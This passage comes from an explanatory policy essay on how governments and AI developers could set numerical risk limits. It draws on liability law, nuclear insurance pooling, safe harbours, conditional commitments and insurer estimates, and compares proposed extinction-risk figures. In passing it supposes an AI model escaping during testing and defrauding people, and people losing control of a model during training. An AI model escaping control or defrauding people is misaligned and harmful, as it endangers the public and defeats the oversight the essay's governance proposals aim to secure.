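How much this helps in court depends on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that a patient whose artery catheter had burst could not sue over its design, because federal regulators had approved the device and the law on medical devices barred the states from adding requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug label that the same regulators had approved, because the law on drugs had no such clause. An AI company would need a law like the one on medical devices to be protected from such suits. People harmed by its AI would then have no claim if the company had met the limit, even when another cheap safeguard would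 have prevented the harm.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework, already carry legal weight in the United States, so courts could also take a recommended number into account. But a regulator who publishes a number takes on the political risk that the companies no longer bear.

### Keeping the analysis confidential

American law protects what a company tells its lawyers to get legal advice. This privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company can't hide a safety study just by copying in a lawyer. Courts have disagreed about a broader privilege for self-criticism. In 1970 a federal court in Washington protected a hospital's internal review of a patient's death, but in 1992 a federal appeals court refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews. The appeals court said companies have enough other reasons to carry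 them out.

Congress can create a privilege by statute. Since 2005, hospitals have been able to send analyses of their errors to registered patient safety organisations and keep those analyses out of most lawsuits, while patients can still get their medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a company's debate over whether to accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but give victims the test results, the risk estimate and the final decision. Victims would still lose evidence of what managers had said, which mattered in the Pinto case. Because privilege covers only what stays confidential, a company might become more willing to choose a number but not to publish it.

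Aviation provides some evidence that people are franker about mistakes when they are protected. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but their warning had not reached other airlines. The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots and others have submitted more than two million reports, though nobody knows how many they would have submitted without the protection.

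A 2001 Danish law made reports from air traffic controllers confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, said it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase came from less serious events.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a database of AI incidents modelled on the American scheme. The database would help people estimate risks, but a controller admitting a mistake is quite different from a company announcing how many disasters it will tolerate.

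### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets set conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for AI developers. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. If a developer volunteered and passed, people harmed by somebody else's misuse of its models could not sue it in tort. Ball compares this to telephone companies, which victims of phone fraud can't sue. The developer would remain liable if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

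The protection would also lapse if the developer acted recklessly. This could discourage developers from writing down limits, because victims could use a written limit as evidence of recklessness. Legislators could fix this by declaring that a limit approved by the certifier is not in itself evidence of recklessness.

Victims of a certified but careless developer could sue only the person who misused the model, who may have no money. Ball points out that only about half of what American defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But that comparison supports a compensation fund, which a safe harbour alone doesn't provide. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary on the proposal, would require certifiers to put up capital that could pay victims. It would also require a damage ceiling, such as $500 million,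 above which the protection ends. Ball treats that ceiling as optional.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a developer with a safe harbour would take the precautions needed to earn the protection and neglect other worthwhile ones. Developers would also choose and pay their certifiers, so lenient certifiers would win business, as lenient credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

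Lawmakers have been wary of shielding developers from liability. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under the version the governor signed in September 2026, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would protect developers even if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, unless the developers had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill requires a public safety plan but has no means of enforcing it.

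The RISE Act, a federal proposal, would offer a safe harbour to developers that publish their evaluation methods and known failure modes, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Legislators could add a numerical risk limit to the disclosures required for that protection.

### Capped and pooled liability

Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. In return, reactor operators must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radioactivity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains. Victims then have much less need to prove carelessness, so a written risk limit would be less useful to them as evidence.

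If a reactor accident caused $10 billion in damage, the site's private insurance would pay the first $500 million. The operators of all 95 covered reactors would split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. They would have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the full amount could take more than four years to arrive. Total payments stop at about $16.3 billion. If the damage exceeded that, Congress would decide whether to add more.

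After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Public damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident have exceeded $90 billion, but the cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

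Pooling also weakens each operator's reason to be careful. Once the site's insurance runs out, the owner of a single reactor pays only about 1% of any further damage from an accident there, up to the cap, though it may also lose the reactor. But pooling gives every operator a reason to watch the others. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, although they were probably also motivated by fear of stricter regulation.

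The proposal in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would preserve more of the incentive for care. In its simplest version, other developers would pay only after the one responsible had run out of money, and riskier companies would owe more. If a developer with $50 billion caused $100 billion in damage, four equally risky competitors would each pay $12.5 billion. A written limit would be no safer for the company that wrote it, but its competitors would have good reason to demand one.

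The nuclear precedent doesn't suggest that a liability cap is enough to get a regulator to state a number. Congress capped nuclear liability in 1957, and the NRC adopted its safety goals 29 years later, after an accident.

### Spreading the political blame

Politicians can hand an unpopular choice to an independent commission. Congress did this in 1988, after blocking most closures of large military bases for about a decade. The commission's list took effect as a whole unless Congress rejected it, so members of Congress could denounce the closure of their local base and still let it happen. In 2010 Congress created a similar board to restrain the costs of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Opponents linked the board to "death panels", and Congress abolished it in 2018 before anyone had been appointed to it. A commission on tolerable deaths from AI would probably have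 more in common with the Medicare board, and voters couldn't remove the commission's members.

Legislators could instead set a range and let an agency choose a limit within it. American air pollution law comes close to this. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to consider stricter standards for any type of factory that poses a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in a million. It also left in place the EPA's practice of treating about 1 in 10,000 as the highest acceptable risk. So legislators can put a number in a statute, at least when it describes one person's risk. The agency still chooses within a hundredfold range and takes the blame for its choice.

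A minister could avoid stating a death toll by setting the limit relative to an existing risk. Using the NRC's ratio, she could say that AI may add no more than 0.1% to a person's existing risk of accidental death. With the accident rate the NRC used, that allows 5 deaths per 10 million people a year, or 35 in a country of 70 million. Journalists could easily calculate that toll, but she could cite the comparison as her reason for it. She would need to use an accident rate from before AI caused many deaths, and, like the NRC's objectives, the rule wouldn't limit the size of a disaster.

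Members of a board could also answer by secret ballot, with only the median and the range published. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman after the committee agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings after a delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, but they saw signs that less experienced members prepared better. Secret answers may therefore be franker but less careful. Secrecy would also prevent shareholders or voters from telling who had chosen a reckless limit. And if every member gave the same answer, the published range would reveal every vote.

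### Commitments that wait for rivals

A company that fears being the first to state a limit could give its figure to an auditor, who would publish every company's figure on the same day. A conditional commitment goes further, since each company signs a binding limit that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Anthropic's current policy contains promises that depend on what competitors do, but does not state a probability.

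The hard part is deciding how many signatures are enough. The five hypothetical developers from the discussion of competition could each spend $2 billion to cut a 1% yearly risk to 0.1%, but how much each gains depends on how many sign.

| Developers that sign | Total yearly risk | Benefit to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 3.2% | $1.7 billion |
| Three | 2.3% | $2.6 billion |
| Four | 1.4% | $3.5 billion |
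| Five | 0.5% | $4.4 billion |

The agreement is worth its cost once three developers sign. But if it takes effect with three signatures, a fourth developer has no reason to join, because it would pay $2 billion for an additional benefit of about $0.9 billion. If the agreement requires all five developers to sign, none can benefit without paying, but any one of them can block it.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had this problem. Before it could take effect, 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which used its position to bargain. It came into force in 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

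Competitors who agree to delay products may also break antitrust law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption for safety agreements. An agreement among American developers wouldn't bind Chinese ones. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* acknowledges that AI progress would continue even if all of Silicon Valley paused.

### Numbers from insurers

An insurance premium can reveal a probability that nobody wanted to state. American nuclear insurers charge an average of about $1.1 million a year to cover a single-reactor site for up to $500 million. If they expect at least to break even on premiums, they must put the yearly chance of paying the full sum below about 1 in 450. Their actual estimate should be much lower, since the premium also has to cover smaller claims, expenses and profit.

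Weil would use this mechanism by requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, which they may currently struggle to buy. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't get as much cover as it might need for lawsuits over emerging AI risks. Weil concedes that premiums would reflect little of the risk of the worst disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than its capital. COVID-19, for example, cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Safe harbours would make premiums even less informative, because insurers have no reason to charge for claims that nobody can bring.

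Governments and investors could bear some of the larger losses. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that would cover AI disasters and charge developers according to their risk, though he notes that no government could pay after an existential catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers would take on extreme risk in return for interest. Riskier developers would pay more.

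A cheaper way to start could be to copy an exercise from terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost. The 2026 scenario combined a hijacked cargo plane destroying data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. The Treasury receives the results in anonymous, aggregated form, so no insurer has to defend a figure in public. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government run a similar exercise for AI.

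However, the Treasury asks about losses, not about how likely the attack is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that underwriters also estimate the probability, independently of the people who write the scenarios. Suppose they estimated that an AI-assisted cyberattack would cause $200 billion in damage and had a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. This would be an estimate of the risk rather than a limit on it, but if officials accepted it and let the developer proceed without more safeguards, outsiders would have a figure for a risk the government had tolerated. The underwriters would have less information than they do for terrorism, where they can consult policies they have already sold.

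| Obstacle | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Regulator sets the number | Victims may lose claims against companies that comply | Protected makers of approved medical devices, but not of drugs |
| Liability | Privilege or confidential reporting | Victims lose internal evidence | Danish controllers reported far more incidents; no evidence on risk limits |
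| Liability | Safe harbour | Victims of careless developers may get nothing; certifiers may be lenient | Rating agencies show the danger of letting companies choose their assessors |
| Liability | Capped and pooled liability | Losses above the cap; weaker incentives for care | Nuclear victims received payments, but safety goals came 29 years after the cap |
| Political blame | Independent commission | Voters can't remove its members | Succeeded for military bases, failed for Medicare |
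| Political blame | Legislated range | The agency still has to choose | Congress put a cancer risk in the Clean Air Act |
| Political blame | Comparison rule | Needs a baseline; doesn't limit the size of a disaster | The NRC adopted a 0.1% ratio |
| Political blame | Secret ballot | Nobody answers for the result | Federal Reserve officials dissented less once transcripts became public |
| Competition | Conditional commitment | Holdouts; antitrust risk | Kyoto took more than seven years to come into force |
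| Lack of risk estimates | Insurers assess scenarios | Produces an estimate, not a limit | At least 90% of relevant insurers respond on terrorism |

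## Testing whether a stated threshold means anything

Suppose one of these arrangements leads a developer to publish a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models cause a biological attack killing 1,000 or more people. The developer might still change nothing about how it operates. Whether the limit restrains the developer depends on what the limit covers, who estimates the risk, what happens after a breach and who can change the rules.

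A risk limit applied separately to each release doesn't limit the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance that AI development leads to human extinction. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If OpenAI considered 2% acceptable for GPT-5, it could accept another 2% for GPT-6, and its competitors could do the same. After 35 such releases, extinction would be more likely than survival. To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, developers would have to limit the risk from each to about 1 in 1,700.

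The people who want to release a model shouldn't be the only ones estimating its risk. Campos and colleagues propose separating the managers who make the decision from a chief risk officer who advises and challenges them. Outsiders would vet the company's tests and run their own, and the tests would aim for an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The rules also have to settle whose estimate counts when the company and an outside tester disagree.

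Breaching a threshold needs to have a definite consequence. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer pause development until its safeguards are strong enough. They apply this to training as well as release, because people could lose control of a model while it is still in training. A developer that promises only to "review" a breach has committed to discussing it, but not to acting on it. A developer also can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to check whether the model breaches the threshold before publication.

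Finally, a limit means little if managers can raise it the week before a release. A stronger rule would require the board or a regulator to approve any increase, and would apply the higher limit only to models whose training had not yet begun. Changes to the method of estimating risk need the same restrictions, because a new method that makes every estimate ten times lower has the same effect as raising the limit tenfold.

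### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Engineers can't work directly to a limit of 1 in 10,000 because they can't measure the chance of an attack directly. Campos and colleagues therefore link the tolerance to two things a developer can measure. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of biological skills. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. A risk model relates the tolerance, the test score and the strength of the safeguards, so that any two of them determine the third.

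In this example, all the figures are invented. Experts estimate the yearly risk of an attack for models with different test scores, assuming no safeguards. The developer then works out how much of that risk its safeguards must remove:

> share to remove = 1 − (tolerance ÷ risk without safeguards)

| Test score | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share to remove if the limit is 1 in 10,000 | Share to remove if the limit is 1 in 100,000 |
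|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 20,000 | None | 80% |
| 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 1 in 100 | 99% | 99.9% |

The developer can also work backward from its safeguards to how capable a model it can build. If its best safeguards remove 95% of the risk and the limit is 1 in 10,000, it can build models with a risk of up to 1 in 500 before safeguards. It would have to stop at a score between 60% and 80%. Campos and colleagues expect developers will usually work in this direction, because few safeguards work against the worst dangers and developers have more control over how capable their models are.

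Removing 99% of the risk is much harder than blocking 99% of dangerous requests, because attackers can keep trying. A filter also doesn't help if thieves steal the model and switch the filter off. If theft accounts for 2% of the risk from the model that scored 80%, even a perfect filter leaves a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the looser limit. Campos and colleagues therefore want separate control indicators for security against theft and for safeguards on use. For the most dangerous models, they add a third kind, for positive evidence that a model won't cause harm, though in early 2025 nobody had a method that gave strong assurance of this.

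In their fictional hacking example, a model that scores 60% on the Cybench benchmark would need "security level 3" to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They concede that links between benchmark scores, security levels and risk are still hard to establish. They propose that developers do most of this work before the final training run, while there is still time to build the security.

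A quick way to test any published tolerance is to make it ten times stricter and see what changes. In the table, the model that scored 60% would then need safeguards that remove 99% of the risk instead of 90%. If no safeguard or release date would change, the tolerance has no effect on decisions.

### One in a million, 8.2 billion times

HSE's lower limit for a member of the public is a one in a million risk of death per year, which is tiny for one person. If AI imposed that risk on each of the world's 8.2 billion people, it would cause an expected 8,200 deaths a year.

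Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction is far higher. Taking his lower figure of 10% within 30 years, and assuming the risk is the same every year:

> 1 − 0.9^(1/30) = 0.0035, or about 0.35% a year

That is about 3,500 times the one-in-a-million limit and 35 times HSE's upper limit for the public. It is also about a third of the ordinary risk of dying, which is roughly 1% a year. The comparison is rough, because HSE's limits apply to a single site and Hinton was estimating the risk from all AI. That risk may also be concentrated in the few years when much more powerful systems first appear.

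It also leaves out the benefits. If AI-designed medicines cut the ordinary risk of dying from 1% to 0.6% a year, adding the 0.35% annual risk of extinction from AI would bring the total to 0.95%. The average living person would be slightly safer with AI than without it, even though humanity would have a 10% chance of ending within 30 years.

That sum leaves out people who have not been born yet. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, which would make a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equivalent to an expected loss of 10 billion lives instead of about 8,000. Häggström has some sympathy with this reasoning but considers it an impractical detour, since the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. He also hesitates to rely on expected deaths alone when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous, because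 decision theorists still disagree about such cases.

### Numbers people have proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has proposed some of the strictest limits. In testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, reported in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk of extinction should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He thought humanity would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year.

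Russell reached a similar figure by comparing AI with nuclear power in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He argued that if one meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the limit for extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That ratio is consistent with a present risk of about 0.1% a year, or 10% spread over a century.

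Russell's figure for a meltdown is 1,000 times stricter than the US NRC's benchmark for severe core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. He asks for extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, although it would kill vastly more people. Applied to the NRC's benchmark, that factor would give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. Extending HSE's criterion for industrial sites in proportion to the number of deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 820 billion a year. HSE did not intend its criterion to be used this way, but the range shows how much the limit depends on the choice of comparison.

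In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) bases a limit on the safety record of commercial flights. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year work out to roughly one accident per 10 million flights, which he suggests as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He doesn't say what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. If it were a year, the limit would be close to Russell's. If it were a conversation with a chatbot, the limit would permit 100 extinctions a day at a billion conversations a day.

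Aaronson's 2% is much looser because, as Häggström explains, he thinks many other things could wipe out humanity, and the hope that AI would save us from them is worth a 2% risk. This could be right if the other dangers are large enough, so anyone who accepts his reasoning still has to estimate them. If they posed a 6% chance of extinction and AI would halve it, a 2% risk from AI would still leave humanity better off, but not if they posed only a 1% chance.

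Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, could accept the test because calculations had shown beyond reasonable doubt that this wouldn't happen. He wasn't sure what level of risk he would have accepted, but thought a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom was probably too high.

Even the loosest of these limits is below many researchers' estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is more than twice Aaronson's limit, though the question also covered outcomes that people would survive.

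All these proposals concern the end of humanity or something close to it, so a developer could meet them and still cause a disaster that killed a million people. NDTV reports that Russell has also urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which would cover such disasters.

### The case against numerical limits

A stated limit can encourage developers to take more risk than they otherwise would. Campos and colleagues describe a tolerance as a "budget" of risk that developers may "spend" on new capabilities. A developer whose models pose a risk of 1 in 50,000 might treat a limit of 1 in 10,000 as permission to make them five times as dangerous.

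Britain's ALARP rule guards against this by requiring operators to keep reducing risk below the upper limit. But it would be a poor replacement for the limit. If a model posed a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe and every further safeguard cost grossly more than it gained, ALARP alone would let the developer go ahead. Ziosi and colleagues describe another established method, risk-bearing capacity, which assesses how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. That protects the organisation, which might survive a disaster that killed thousands of people outside it.

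People may also adjust their estimates to meet the limit. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure of the Space Shuttle. After the Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch. The engineers were much closer, since two of the Shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster.

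This is a serious objection, but it applies to vague limits too. Under a policy with no numerical tolerance, Holden Karnofsky still felt pressure to underestimate what Anthropic's models could do. Because NASA's managers had named a figure, Feynman could show that they and their engineers disagreed by a factor of 1,000. If the managers had promised only "acceptable" risk, he would have had much less to compare.

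Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who wrote the risk management framework with Campos and colleagues, reply that a developer sets a tolerance anyway when it chooses its safeguards. They add that without a defined limit, risk can keep rising as models improve and the safeguards fall further behind. Until regulators set a limit, Murray and Papadatos want developers to consult the public, publish their own limits, and justify any large departure from other industries' norms. Stelling and colleagues likewise told Google DeepMind to state the tolerance it was already using. This argument answers the claim that a company can avoid choosing a number, but it doesn't show that the company will choose a good one or estimate its risks honestly.

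Publishing a limit also doesn't mean that the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers. But hardly any large project would go ahead if every person on Earth could veto a new technology, so Häggström looks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A published number would give those voters something definite to argue about, but people abroad would face the same risk without a vote.

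Some critics would rather prohibit the most dangerous systems. In October 2025 Russell and about 800 others signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until developers could do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Under a ban, officials would not have to estimate the risk of each new system, and developers would have to show that a system is safe before building it, which is an advantage when risk estimates are this poor. A ban would not settle how much risk to accept from models already in use.

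Somebody would also have to decide when to lift the ban. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell says that artificial general intelligence should come only once scientists are convinced it is safe and the public broadly accepts it. He admits that "safe" is fairly easy to define for aircraft but hard to define for AI. The definition could include his own limit of 1 in 100 million a year, in which case the ban would need a numerical tolerance too.
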